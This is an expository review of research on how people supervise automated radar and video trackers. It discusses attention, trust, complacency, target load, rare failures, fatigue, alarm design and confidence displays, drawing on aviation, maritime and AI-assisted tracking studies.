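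Attention may also affect trust. People who seldom look at a system see less of what it does, so they may misjudge how good it is. Sato and colleagues favoured this explanation for the lower trust under load, but noted that the causal relationship remains largely unknown.

These experiments provide little evidence about unflagged errors. In the 2019 and 2022 studies, the warning light gave false alarms but never missed a failure. Participants could therefore ignore the gauges until the light came on without missing a failure, much like an operator whose tracker makes no errors except losing targets, which it marks with an X. The researchers also analyzed the warning light and the gauges as a single area, so they could not separate looks at the automation's output from looks at the raw data.

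Trust can appear to increase or reduce attention depending on which area researchers measure. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people in a simulated self-driving car looked at the displays inside the car for longer when they trusted the car more. An operator who trusts the tracker might similarly look more at the markers and less at the raw scene.

Reliability may affect monitoring mostly independently of trust. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, while trust seemed to make little difference. In SEEV terms, people may simply have expected fewer errors from the more reliable automation. Trusting a system's performance is close to believing it will seldom fail, so the two are hard to tell apart. To show that trust has its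 own effect, a researcher would have to ask operators how often they think the tracker fails, then test whether trust still predicts where they look after accounting for their answers.

### Attention as a sign of distrust

If people sense that an AI's answer is wrong, they might pay more attention to it before they can say why. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tested this idea without relying on eye movements. People learned to sort abstract shapes into two types. They then saw pairs of shapes with a label and were asked to imagine that the label came from an AI. The two shapes flickered up to a tenth of a second apart, and people judged which had flickered first. People notice a shape's flicker sooner when they pay more attention to that shape, so their judgements over many trials show how they divided their attention.

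The 49 people analysed divided their attention evenly between a correctly labelled shape and a wrongly labelled one, which received an estimated 49% to 51%. They processed the flickers slightly more slowly when labels were wrong, but the evidence for this was weak, and the slowdown was unrelated to how well they judged the labels. Neither the division of attention nor the processing speed worked as a sign of healthy distrust.

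The labels may have been too hard to judge for distrust to appear. In a preliminary experiment, people sorted only 66% of similar shapes correctly. Half of the labels in the main experiment were wrong, so people had reason to doubt every label. Errors are much rarer for a tracker operator, who also has much longer to look.

Another finding may be more relevant to tracking. When one shape was easier to sort than the other, the easier one received about 55% of the attention. Peters and colleagues suggest this may have happened because people had little time to answer. If busy tracker operators behave the same way, they will attend to the markers they can confirm quickly and neglect the doubtful ones. This would be worse than looking at every marker equally, but no experiment with a tracker has established that it happens.

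### Individual attention profiles

Averages also conceal differences between operators. Zhou and colleagues built a tool that describes how one person's attention moves while they watch two robots through six video feeds. It records their gaze and selects shifts between feeds where the person looked at each feed for at least a tenth of a second. It then replays some of these shifts and asks why they left one feed and why they turned to the other. A language model uses the answers to explain further shifts and to draft a summary, which the person reviews. The resulting profile describes the person's recurring gaze shifts and the reasons they gave for them. Participants shared some patterns and differed in others.

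This method is meant to show why a person looked somewhere, which eye tracking alone cannot do. An experimenter could pause the replay where two targets cross and ask whether the operator had compared them or only seen that both still had markers. The answer would depend on memory, and people may give a sensible reason for a look that had none. The experimenter could test the answers by including some crossings at which the markers swapped targets. If the answers are accurate, operators who say they compared the targets should notice more of the swaps than those who say they only looked for the markers.

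## Target load, competing tasks, rare failures and time on watch

Whether operators notice a tracker's error depends partly on conditions they can't control: how many targets there are, what other work they have, how often the tracker fails and how long they have been on watch. Most experiments on these conditions used simulated air traffic control or simulated flying, without a tracker. In some, the failures were plain to see, like an X on the Canadian display. In others, people had to compare one thing with another to find a failure, as they must with a swap, so these experiments are the better guide to unflagged errors.

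### Target load

In the 1970s, researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected automation to turn air traffic controllers into monitors who would step in only when the computer missed something. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, tested how the number of aircraft affects performance in this role. They gave 48 male students a simulated radar display with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft, each labeled with its identity, altitude and speed. For two hours the students looked for an altitude that had changed to 999, which the experimenters described as a malfunction the computer had not detected. A 999 appeared about every three minutes and stayed for up to a minute.

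The students took 2.5 seconds on average to find the change among 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds among 8 and 7.6 seconds among 16. Only the 16-aircraft group differed significantly from the others. In all, the students missed one of the 1,920 changes.

A straight line fitted to the three averages shows search time rising by about 0.43 seconds for each extra aircraft. If the students had checked the aircraft one at a time in a fixed order, they would have found a change after half a round on average, so each aircraft would have taken a little under 0.9 seconds to check. Real scanning is less orderly, but the doubling of search time between 8 and 16 aircraft is roughly what a one-by-one search would produce.

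*The Effect of Visual Taskload on Critical Flicker Frequency (CFF) Change* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1985) used a later version of the task, which added an event that, unlike the 999, required interpretation. Forty students watched 8 or 16 aircraft moving along two flight paths. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, a change as easy to see as the 999. At other times, two aircraft on the same path reached the same altitude. Each number looked normal by itself, so a student could find the match only by comparing aircraft. Both events lasted 90 seconds unless the student responded.

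| Result | 8 aircraft | 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed the Xs at least once | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| People who missed a matching altitude at least once | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average of each person's longest time to find a match, first half hour | 14.4 s | 39.3 s |
| Average of each person's longest time to find a match, last half hour | 21.5 s | 41.7 s |

The number of comparisons probably explains much of this difference. Four aircraft on one path make 6 pairs, and eight make 28, so doubling the aircraft raised the total across both paths from 12 pairs to 56. The 90-second limit exaggerates the difference somewhat. As the 1985 paper points out, people might have found the missed matches with more time, and at the lower load even a slow search finished well within the limit.

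The same arithmetic applies to crossing tracks. Eight ships make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120, so if the ships keep similar courses in the same stretch of water, doubling their number produces about four times as many close passes, and the tracker can swap its markers at each one. More targets therefore give the supervisor more work, and they also increase the need for the tracker, since people in the 1998 simulation could not keep up with even eight by hand.

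Checking more targets also takes longer. Suppose an operator needs four seconds to inspect a marker and its trail, and has 20 seconds to spare in each 40-second update. Checking eight markers takes 1.6 updates and checking sixteen takes 3.2. The kink left by a swap can stay on the Canadian display for four updates, so the operator can still reach it in time. But the operator also has more repairs to make with sixteen targets. If these cut the spare time to 10 seconds per update, checking all sixteen takes 6.4 updates, and more than a third of the kinks disappear before the operator reaches them.

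A person with nothing else to do seems able to check eight targets. In the 1985 experiment, 19 of the 20 people watching eight aircraft found every matching altitude in two hours. People in the Canadian simulation had no more than eight targets but left swaps uncorrected, perhaps because a kink in a trail is harder to read than two equal numbers and because they had other work to do.

### Competing tasks and steady reliability

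*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on competing tasks. Forty people took part in two experiments using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main condition, they did three tasks at once: steering a drifting symbol back to the centre of a window, keeping the fuel in two tanks at a set level by switching pumps, and supervising an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

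*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal range. When the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. These misses were therefore unflagged failures, although the gauge showed the fault directly.

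For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, catching either 14 of the 16 faults in every 10-minute block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels with each block. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation caught no faults in the last 20 minutes.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people with the alternating automation caught significantly more of the failures. They caught over 80% after the fourth block, while people with constant automation stayed at a low level. When the automation stopped working, the constant group improved but still caught fewer failures than the alternating group. The alternating group was no worse at steering or fuel management, and it responded to failures about as fast as the constant group.

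People who faced more failures were not consistently better at noticing them. Before the final shutdown, people with constant 56.25% automation faced 70 failures, those with alternating automation faced 45, and those with constant 87.5% automation faced 20. The alternating group did best, and the two constant groups did not differ significantly from each other. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly meet the same behaviour settle early on a view of the automation and stop revising it. They had predicted the result for this reason, but they measured only the failures people caught, not what people believed about the automation.

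They described the poor monitoring as complacency. The earlier objection by Moray and Inagaki applies here, because nobody worked out how often an ideal operator would have looked at the gauges. The instructions also told people to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, so people who seldom looked at the gauges were partly following instructions. But both groups had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why only one group monitored well.

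The 10-second limit matters when applying the result to a tracker, because tracker errors usually last longer. Someone who checks the gauges at regular intervals and recognises every fault will catch 80% of them by looking every 12.5 seconds, but 40% by looking every 25 seconds. A fairly small change in habits can therefore produce a large change in detection. An operator who inspected a pair of crossing markers every 25 seconds would see the 160-second kink at least six times, so the same lapse in attention would reduce detection much less, provided that the operator could recognise the kink.

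When people in the 1993 experiments had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. So steady reliability led people to miss failures only when they also had other work to do.

A tracker's supervisor always has competing tasks, and McFadden's finding that busy operators were worst at detecting automation errors also suggests that such tasks impair detection. They may do less harm than in the cockpit, however, because steering takes a person's eyes away from the gauges, while searching for new ships involves looking at the display that shows the markers, or at the table beside it.

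Even if its settings stay the same all day, a tracker does well in open water and badly when ships cross or noise increases, so its reliability could alternate much as it did for the more successful group. This would help only if the operator noticed the bad periods, and an operator who overlooks swaps may think the tracker's performance is constant.

### Rare failures

Automation that misses one fault in eight is far less reliable than a navy or an airline would want. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, people controlled a simulated flight by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays for failures. Highly reliable automation severely impaired their monitoring, and the impairment grew as they gained experience of the system. They also detected failures less well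 when the monitoring task was harder. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

As the automation became more reliable, people trusted it more and their monitoring declined. Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, is a dissertation that appears to describe the same two studies. In it, people who reported trusting automation more, having more confidence in it and using it more often also monitored worse overall. These results don't establish that trust caused the decline, because people also have reason to expect to find nothing wrong when they check a more reliable system.

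That reason can be strong even for a careful person. Suppose an operator begins a watch expecting one check in ten to reveal an error, and holds this belief as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier checks. After 90 more checks without an error, a reasonable estimate is one in 100. Each check is now a tenth as likely to reveal an error as it was at the start, while the other work is just as urgent. If the tracker then makes its first swap, the operator has less reason to check than at any earlier point in the watch.

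Some naval searches routinely involve events this rare. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching sonar images of the seabed for threats, notes that operators often go through whole sets of data without encountering one. In tracker supervision, the rare event may instead be the software's mistake about a clearly visible ship.

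An FAA experiment found much less harm from rare failures. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) used the 16-aircraft task with the three Xs and the matching altitudes. Twenty students had an aid that announced when two aircraft on a path were at the same altitude, and another 20 had to find every match themselves. Over two hours the aid caught 22 of the 24 matches, missing one in the first half hour and one near the end. The paper compares how the two groups handled those two events.

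| Event missed by the aid | Group | People who detected it | Average time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | With aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s |
| Early in the session | Without aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 s |
| Near the end | With aid | 15 of 20 | 26.0 s |
| Near the end | Without aid | 16 of 20 | 23.9 s |

The aid doubled the time people took to notice its first failure, a significant difference. By the end of the session, the groups were about equal in how many people noticed the failure and how quickly. Thackray and Touchstone had expected reliance on the aid to grow during the session and were surprised to find the opposite.

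They suggest that the instructions kept people alert. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid would probably miss a few matches and that catching these was an important part of the job. The students took this seriously and rated their effort and attentiveness about the same as the other group did. The early failure may also have helped, because everyone in the aided group caught it and so had seen that the aid could be wrong when it was silent.

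People in the aided group also had to keep scanning because the aid did not flag the Xs. They had to find these 12 events by looking over the same data blocks that showed the altitudes. Both groups found the Xs equally fast. Searching for new ships may likewise keep a tracker's supervisor looking where swaps would show, unless the ships appear in a table of signals and the swaps only in the trails.

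The FAA result contradicts Bailey and Scerbo less directly than it seems to. An aid that misses two matches in two hours is unreliable by operational standards, and the students had no separate manual task, such as flying, to draw their attention away. With 20 people in each group and one late failure per person, the experiment could also have missed a considerable effect, since a true drop in late detection from 80% to 60% would usually not have been statistically significant.

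Research on rare failures generally yields little data per participant, because failures stop being rare if an experimenter includes many of them. With a single failure, each participant scores either 100% or zero, depending on whether they happen to look at the right place in time. Researchers then need many participants to get a usable detection rate, and they cannot determine whether any one person is consistently good at finding errors.

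### Time on watch

In classic laboratory tests of vigilance, people watch for faint, brief signals and begin to miss more of them within minutes. According to Thackray and colleagues, the decline usually levels off within the first half hour. They also cite an early critic, Elliott, who said that close simulations of radar and asdic (an early form of sonar) had never shown this kind of decline. Radar signals tend to be visible and to last, so an operator who overlooks one often has another chance to notice it.

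People can be less likely to detect an automation failure later in a session, even a short one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people one failure to detect during a 30-minute session. More people caught it in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. Fatigue could explain this, but so could the learning process described above, because by the last 10 minutes people had already watched the automation succeed for 20 minutes.

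In the two-hour FAA experiments, the effect of time on watch depended on the target load. In the 1977 study, only the people watching 16 aircraft became slower. Their quickest responses changed little, but their slowest lengthened from an average of 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 in the last. Thackray and colleagues took this as a sign of more frequent lapses of attention. If people had been working at a slower pace, their quick responses should have slowed too.

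Electrodes near the eye showed that a few of the students sometimes closed their eyes, at least partly, while a 999 was on the screen. The closures lasted only 2.4 seconds on average, too short to explain delays of 17 seconds or more. They may still be a sign that these students were drowsy.

In *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, Thackray and Touchstone (1988) looked more closely at what happens during a miss by having 48 people watch 16 aircraft for two hours without any aid. Nobody missed the three Xs, and the time to find them stayed at about 9 seconds. The time to find a matching altitude rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half hour to 28.8 in the last, and people missed 4% of matches in the first hour and 13% in the second.

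A camera on the console recorded the participants' faces. Of the 98 missed matches, 40 had a complete and usable recording, and in 39 of these the person scanned the display with open eyes throughout the 90 seconds. The recordings were too coarse to show which aircraft the person looked at. But together with the steady times for the Xs, they suggest that people kept scanning but increasingly failed to make the comparison.

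This bears on why operators miss swaps. The 1988 task had no automatic detection, so reliance on automation could not have caused these misses. People can watch a display attentively, find every obvious fault and still overlook an error they could see only by comparing two aircraft. On a long watch, an operator might therefore keep responding promptly to every X while missing more and more of the swaps. Supervisors who judged the operator's alertness by the response to flagged errors would not notice the decline.

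People did the other parts of the job about as well at the end as at the beginning. Once they had noticed a match, they decided just as quickly whether the aircraft were on a collision course. They also remembered which pairs they had already dealt with, followed the procedure correctly and moved the cursor just as fast. If this carries over to tracking, a tired operator will have more trouble noticing a swap than repairing one. That is uncertain, though, because repairing a swap takes more steps and a better memory of earlier events than anything in the FAA task.

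In the 1989 results, the average detection times near the end of the session leave out the people who never responded. If each of them is counted as taking 90 seconds, the least they could have taken, the late averages become 42 seconds with the aid and 37 without it. The early averages were 28 seconds with the aid and 14 without it. Time on watch thus slowed both groups considerably, and the aid made a difference mainly at the start. However, the early and late events were different pairs of aircraft, and the later pairs may have been harder to spot.

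### Fatigue or too little to find?

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for a decline that appears only under heavy load. The 1985 study supported it by measuring critical flicker frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady, which falls when people are mentally tired. It fell by about one flash per second in the people who had watched 16 aircraft and did not change significantly in those who had watched 8.

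However, this measure is only weakly linked to missed events. People whose flicker frequency fell more did not miss significantly more matches in the second hour, and the size of the fall was unrelated to how much they slowed down. Participants also reported the same increase in sleepiness and boredom regardless of load. How tired operators feel may be a poor guide to when their checking has started to get worse.

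Thackray and colleagues discuss another explanation, that people may gradually put less effort into looking when each look is less likely to find anything, as it is with 16 aircraft rather than 4 and the same number of events. They review an earlier experiment by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein, in which people watched up to 32 symbols for 100 minutes. With the most symbols and few changes, average detection time rose from 8 seconds to 22. When changes came about twice as often, the decline in performance associated with the crowded display disappeared.

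Fatigue alone does not easily explain that, since people with more events to respond to were doing at least as much work. It suggests that a crowded display becomes harder to monitor over time largely because most looks find nothing. But in an experiment by Adams, Stenson and Humes with 12 events an hour, detection slowed by only about one second over three hours, whether the display had 6 symbols or 36. Thackray and colleagues had no ready explanation for the disagreement.

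What people have to do after noticing an event may also affect how well they keep watch. Thackray and Touchstone mention an experiment by Adams and colleagues in which people who only had to report a change got worse over three hours, while those who also had to judge what kind of change it was and where it had occurred did not. The additional judgments seem to have sustained their attention. The extra work in the 1993 cockpit experiments, by contrast, had nothing to do with the gauges and drew people away from them. A tracker's supervisor has both kinds of work, since repairing a lost target requires a close look at the tracks, while a radio call or a report does not.

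### What tests with a tracker have covered

Experiments with a simulated tracker have examined load and reliability, but mostly by varying the number of targets that the person and tracker followed together. The second 1998 experiment compared six targets with eight, but it had too few swaps to show whether people miss a larger share of swaps with eight. The tracker's reliability also stayed the same for two sessions at a time, so the experiment didn't test anything like the 10-minute alternation that helped people monitor their gauges.

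Failures were common in that experiment. With eight targets and 30 updates in a 20-minute run, a tracker that is 89% reliable fails about 26 times, and the display flagged most of those failures. This constantly reminded the operator that the tracker was imperfect. A tracker that loses one ship a day would provide no such reminders, so the 1998 results provide little evidence of how well people would check it.

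The runs also lasted only 20 minutes, compared with the half hour over which Molloy and Parasuraman found an effect and the two hours over which detection declined in the FAA experiments. Participants came back for several sessions, so the Canadian results reflect experience with the tracker, but they don't show how people perform in the second hour of a continuous watch.

In tracker supervision, the effects of load, error rarity and fatigue are hard to separate because all three change together. More ships mean more crossings, so a heavier load makes errors more common, which may give the operator more reason to check, but it also leaves less time to do so. A long quiet watch tires the operator and also provides more evidence that the tracker works. An experimenter who only compares early errors with late ones, or busy displays with quiet ones, will measure a mixture of these effects.

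Two changes to a long session could separate the effects of fatigue and expectation. A rest in the middle should reduce fatigue without changing the operator's opinion of the tracker. If detection then recovers, fatigue was probably responsible for much of the decline. The experimenter could instead point out an obvious swap, which should change the operator's opinion without providing rest. If detection recovers after that, the operator had come to expect too few errors. To isolate load, the experimenter would add ships that never pass near another one while keeping the number of swaps the same.

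Questioning the operator repeatedly during the session would help to interpret the result. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a simulated air traffic control task. Automation helped people to detect conflicts between aircraft, and they had to step in when it failed to resolve one. The researchers periodically asked people about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement to find out which of these predicted how well the same person would take over. People whose automation did less of the task resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose automation did more.

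## Display features that reveal or hide tracker errors

Designers can choose what the display shows after a tracker error. Suppose a ferry making 15 knots crosses the path of a fishing boat making 5. The tracker has labeled the ferry track 7 and the boat track 12, but at the crossing it swaps the labels. A display that draws only current markers and their numbers contains no evidence of the swap. To notice it, the operator would have to remember that track 7 had been the faster vessel.

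### Marks and alarms for lost targets

If the tracker had lost the boat at the crossing, a modern ship's radar would have alerted the operator. The International Maritime Organization's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers radars installed since July 2008, calls for an alert whenever the radar loses a tracked target that is still within range. The display should also clearly mark the target's last position, so the operator knows where to start looking.

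The alert is delayed because the system treats a target as lost only after six scans in a row without an echo, according to *Usage of ATA*, a chapter in a marine radar manual. If the antenna turns once every three seconds, that takes 18 seconds, in which the ferry travels about 140 metres. The delay keeps the alarm from sounding every time a wave hides a small boat. But it also gives the boat's track time to pick up the ferry's echo, and then no alarm sounds. According to the manual, the radar may treat targets as one when they come within about 0.03 nautical miles (55 metres) of each other, and may then swap them or lose one. Rain, rough sea and nearby land can have the same effect.

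The marine standards are much less demanding when targets swap. The 1995 International Maritime Organization (IMO) standard for plotting aids defines a "target swop" as radar data for a tracked target becoming wrongly associated with another tracked target or with an echo that the radar is not tracking. The definition therefore covers both a swap between two ships and a jump to clutter. Under the standard, a radar should keep following any target clearly visible on 5 of 10 scans, provided that no swap occurs. Another IMO standard for plotting aids contains the same exception.

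The current standard leaves out the exception and says only that the possibility of swaps should be "minimized by design". Neither it nor the 1995 standard calls for an alarm when a swap happens. The 1995 standard calls for manufacturers to describe how rain, waves and weak echoes cause tracking errors, so an officer may know from training that swaps occur but have no indication on the screen when one does.

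### What a swap alarm would need

An alarm can mark only failures that some test detects, and a swapped track has already passed the tracker's own test. To detect the swap, the system needs evidence the tracker did not use when it matched the signals.

At sea, some of this evidence comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which many ships use to broadcast their identity and position by radio. Under the current standard, the display merges a broadcast and a radar track into one symbol when they agree in position and motion. If they later differ enough, the display should show two separate targets, but "No alarm should be raised."

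Suppose the ferry broadcasts and the fishing boat does not. Before the crossing, the ferry's broadcast and track 7 share a symbol. After the swap, track 7 moves away with the boat, so the display separates it from the ferry's broadcast. The broadcast should then merge with track 12, which is now on the ferry. The ferry keeps its correct name throughout, and the only lasting sign of the error is that the boat has changed from number 12 to number 7. This sequence follows from the standard's rules, not from a test, and a real radar might take time to regroup the symbols.

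AIS therefore limits the harm from a swap but does not draw attention to it. It does not help when neither vessel broadcasts, and a naval operator may be particularly interested in such vessels.

On video, a second AI model can provide the additional evidence. *When Trackers Fail* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether a tracker is still following the same target. The model receives an early image of the target in a green box and later frames with the tracker's box in red. It is instructed to find the target before looking at the red box, presumably so that the box does not influence the search. It should report an error if the red box is on a different object, if the box covers well under half of a fully visible target, or if the target is in view but has no box.

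Such a check can detect a swap between a person in a red coat and one in a grey coat, even when both boxes moved smoothly and received regular updates. It is less likely to detect a swap between two people in the same uniform.

### How false alarms reduce the response

A system could also warn the operator whenever two tracks pass close together. Most of these warnings would be false, because most close passes do not end in a swap. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical cargo scanner that detects 90% of threats and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless items. If 100 of 10,100 items contain a threat, the scanner raises 590 alarms, of which 90 are real. The developer sees good detection and false alarm rates, but 85% of the alarms the operator gets are false.

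The same arithmetic applies to swap warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 close passes end in a swap, and the warning catches 90% of the swaps but also sounds on 20% of the other passes. The operator gets 235 warnings, of which 45 (19%) are real. If a better tracker made only 10 swaps, only 4% of the warnings would be real, so improving the tracker makes its warnings less believable unless the warning improves too.

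Cazares describes two cases in which people silenced alarms that had become a nuisance. In 1987, someone aboard a warship off Bahrain had turned off an audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the screen flashed a sign that an Iraqi jet was approaching, and the attack killed 37 sailors. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles airport silenced an alert after a false alarm, and two days later two aircraft narrowly missed each other there. These cases don't show how often people disable alarms, or whether the sound would have prevented the outcome. The drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues is better evidence that false alarms affect attention, since pilots whose alarm was mostly false took much longer to look at the gauges than pilots with a perfect alarm.

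The 1995 marine standard lets the observer switch off the audible warning. The current standard lets the observer disable the alarm for lost AIS targets, but the display must clearly indicate that the alarm is off. Without that indication, someone taking over the watch might interpret silence as a sign that the radar had lost nothing.

Cazares recommends a second check on each alarm before it reaches the operator. In the cargo example, a more expensive scanner examines only the 590 suspicious items and raises 108 alarms, 88 of them real. This second check increases the share of real alarms from 15% to 81% but misses two more threats. For the swap warnings, suppose a check of the targets' appearance keeps 90% of the real warnings and 10% of the false ones. The operator would then get about 60 warnings instead of 235, and two in three would be real, but the system would miss about 10 of the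 50 swaps instead of 5.

This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, but they may not, because two people who overlap in the picture are hard to tell apart by both position and appearance. Giving warnings only where swaps are common would also make them more believable. In the drone footage of *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, scenes with sparser traffic produced significantly fewer identity switches, so a designer might require stronger evidence before giving a warning there.

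### Path histories

A path history still shows some evidence of the swap after the ships have separated. If the ferry and the boat were on straight courses that crossed at 60 degrees, each track now contains a bend of about 60 degrees. At a crossing angle of 10 degrees, the bend would be hard to see, but the change of speed might still be visible. At 15 knots the ferry covers about 310 metres in 40 seconds, while the boat covers about 100. If the display marks past positions with dots at equal time intervals, the spacing between dots suddenly narrows on track 7 and widens on track 12.

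The 1995 IMO standard requires the display to show at least four past positions, equally spaced in time, when the observer requests them. The 1998 Canadian display instead connected the last five positions with a solid line, which makes their spacing harder to judge. It also drew a short line showing each marker's course and speed, calculated from the last two updates. Just after a swap, those two updates come from different ships, so the line may point along neither ship's course, but it looks normal again by the next update.

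A ship's radar can also display a target's trail, an artificial afterglow left by the raw radar echoes. The 1995 standard distinguishes the trail from the target's history, which is the tracker's record of a track's past positions. After the swap, the ferry's trail runs straight through the crossing while track 7's history turns away from it, so an operator who displays both can see the disagreement without remembering anything about the ships.

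Trails do not always show which ship is which. Two ships leave an X whether they cross on straight courses or meet, turn and continue on each other's course. If their speeds are similar, the operator can only judge that two straight courses are more likely than two simultaneous turns. The tracker's prediction usually relies on the same assumption, so the operator's judgement is most useful when the tracker has followed a stray echo or lost its estimate of a ship's motion.

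How long the evidence stays on the screen depends on the number of past positions shown and the time between updates. McFadden and colleagues note that an operational tactical display probably updates at intervals of minutes, rather than every 40 seconds. With two-minute updates, five positions would keep a bend on the screen for up to eight minutes. Fifteen positions at 40-second intervals would keep it there for more than nine. But fifteen positions for each of eight targets would put 120 on the screen, and the extra lines would be most tangled where paths cross. The current marine standard lets the user vary the length of the trails, so an officer can lengthen them for a closer look and shorten them afterwards.

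### Scores and separate signal tables

The feedback window in the 1998 simulation provided another clue to a swap. With all eight targets assigned to the tracker, a swap lowers the share of correctly updated targets by 25 percentage points. But a tracker with 78% reliability fails on nearly two of eight targets in an average update, so one swap may look like an ordinary poor result. The table shows how long each clue could last on that display.

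| Clue | Longest time on screen | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Odd direction of the course-and-speed line | 1 update (40 seconds) | Whether the target has turned |
| Bend in the five-position trail | 4 updates (160 seconds) | Whether the target has turned |
| Drop in the ten-update score graph | 9 updates (6 minutes) | Which markers are wrong |

Participants in the first experiment had all three clues, but many misassociations still went uncorrected. The clues were therefore not enough, but we can't tell whether they helped, because nobody worked without them. The second experiment had no score in its test runs, but it produced too few swaps for a comparison.

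Splitting the signals between two tables may have made checking harder. This is an inference from the display's design, because the experiments did not compare layouts. Suppose a marker jumps to a noise signal of strength 12 while its target's real signal, of strength 60, is nearby. The noise signal is in the tracker's table and the real one is in the manual table, so to compare them the operator has to remember the bearing and distance of one while opening the other table. In a single table sorted by bearing, the two could appear in neighbouring rows.

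Opening the tracker's table also hid the signals in which people were searching for new targets, so they had to interrupt their search to check the tracker's matches or its score. However, moving matched signals to a separate table left fewer signals to search. A designer could keep most of this benefit by leaving the matched signals in the main table but showing them in grey, each with the number of the marker it updated.

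A combined table would do less for a swap, unless it also showed each marker's previous signal strength.

### Confidence displays

A display can give a confidence figure for each track, but the figure may measure the wrong thing. Suppose that at the crossing the tracker's chosen pairing has squared distances of 1.5 for each track, or 3.0 in total. The opposite pairing has a total of 3.8. Both signals are well inside the 99% gate, whose limit is 9.21, so a figure based on how well each signal fits its track would be high for both. But if the two pairings were equally likely beforehand and the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the tracker chose correctly is

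1 / (1 + e^(−(3.8 − 3.0)/2)) = 60%

On the next update, a newly calculated figure returns to nearly 100%, but there is still a 40% chance that the ships have exchanged numbers. To help people detect swaps, the display has to keep showing that doubt until new evidence of identity arrives, such as an AIS report or a clear view of the target.

Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, studied a task close to tracker supervision. Participants used a simulated system that helped them detect and track targets on security video and showed different levels of information about its confidence. When this information was reliable, their workload fell significantly and they had more capacity for a secondary task. This spare capacity should help them catch errors, because operators miss the most automation errors when they are busy. But the lower workload does not prove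 that they caught more, since workload also falls when people stop checking.

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about where people put their effort. In the study, 120 people corrected boxes that an AI had drawn around objects in still images of traffic. One group used an ordinary interface. For the other group, the colour of each box's border ranged from blue to red according to how uncertain the AI was about the position of the box's edges.

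Without the colours, people were less likely to adjust the uncertain boxes than the certain ones, and they spent effort on boxes that were already good. With the colours, this pattern reversed. The AI's boxes had an average overlap of 86.9% with carefully redrawn ones. People raised this to 88.3% without the colours and 89.0% with them, so the colours made their improvement about half as large again. Average time per image fell from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds with the colours, although this was not significant on a stricter, two-sided test. Both benefits came mainly from the harder images.

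Participants reviewed still images, so targets could not move, arrive or swap identities. The results still show that people can be guided to the right boxes when the displayed uncertainty matches the error they need to find. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues emphasise that an AI can classify an object as a car with high confidence and still draw the box in the wrong place. A tracker can likewise indicate with high confidence that a marker is on a ship when it is on the wrong ship. Coloured borders also made people less likely to adjust boxes marked as certain. If a swapped track turns blue again after one update, the colour could lead the operator away from the error.

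### Explanations

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found little benefit from explaining an automated aid's decisions to people doing a simulated naval task. The analysis covered 126 people, who each moved their own ship around a display to find out which of six others was hunting or shadowing it. The aid highlighted the most likely ship in yellow. Half of the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves fitted shadowing.

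The highlight raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 75%, and people reached a decision in fewer moves. They would have done better by always following the aid, which was right 87% of the time. People accepted the aid's choice on 71% of the trials where it was wrong. The reported averages imply that they also rejected about one correct highlight in ten.

The explanation did not significantly change accuracy, the number of moves or how often people followed wrong advice. It raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. People took about half a second longer to move when the explanation first appeared, so they probably read it. After the aid was withdrawn, both groups did poorly. Those who had seen explanations got 50% correct and the others got 39%, but the difference was not significant.

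Patton and colleagues suggest that people learned little from the explanatory sentence that they could not see for themselves. Once participants had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. Keeping track of past moves may also have left them with too little mental capacity to use the explanation. Reviews that Patton and colleagues cite usually find that explaining an aid's reasoning improves performance, so this result does not show that explanations are unhelpful in general.

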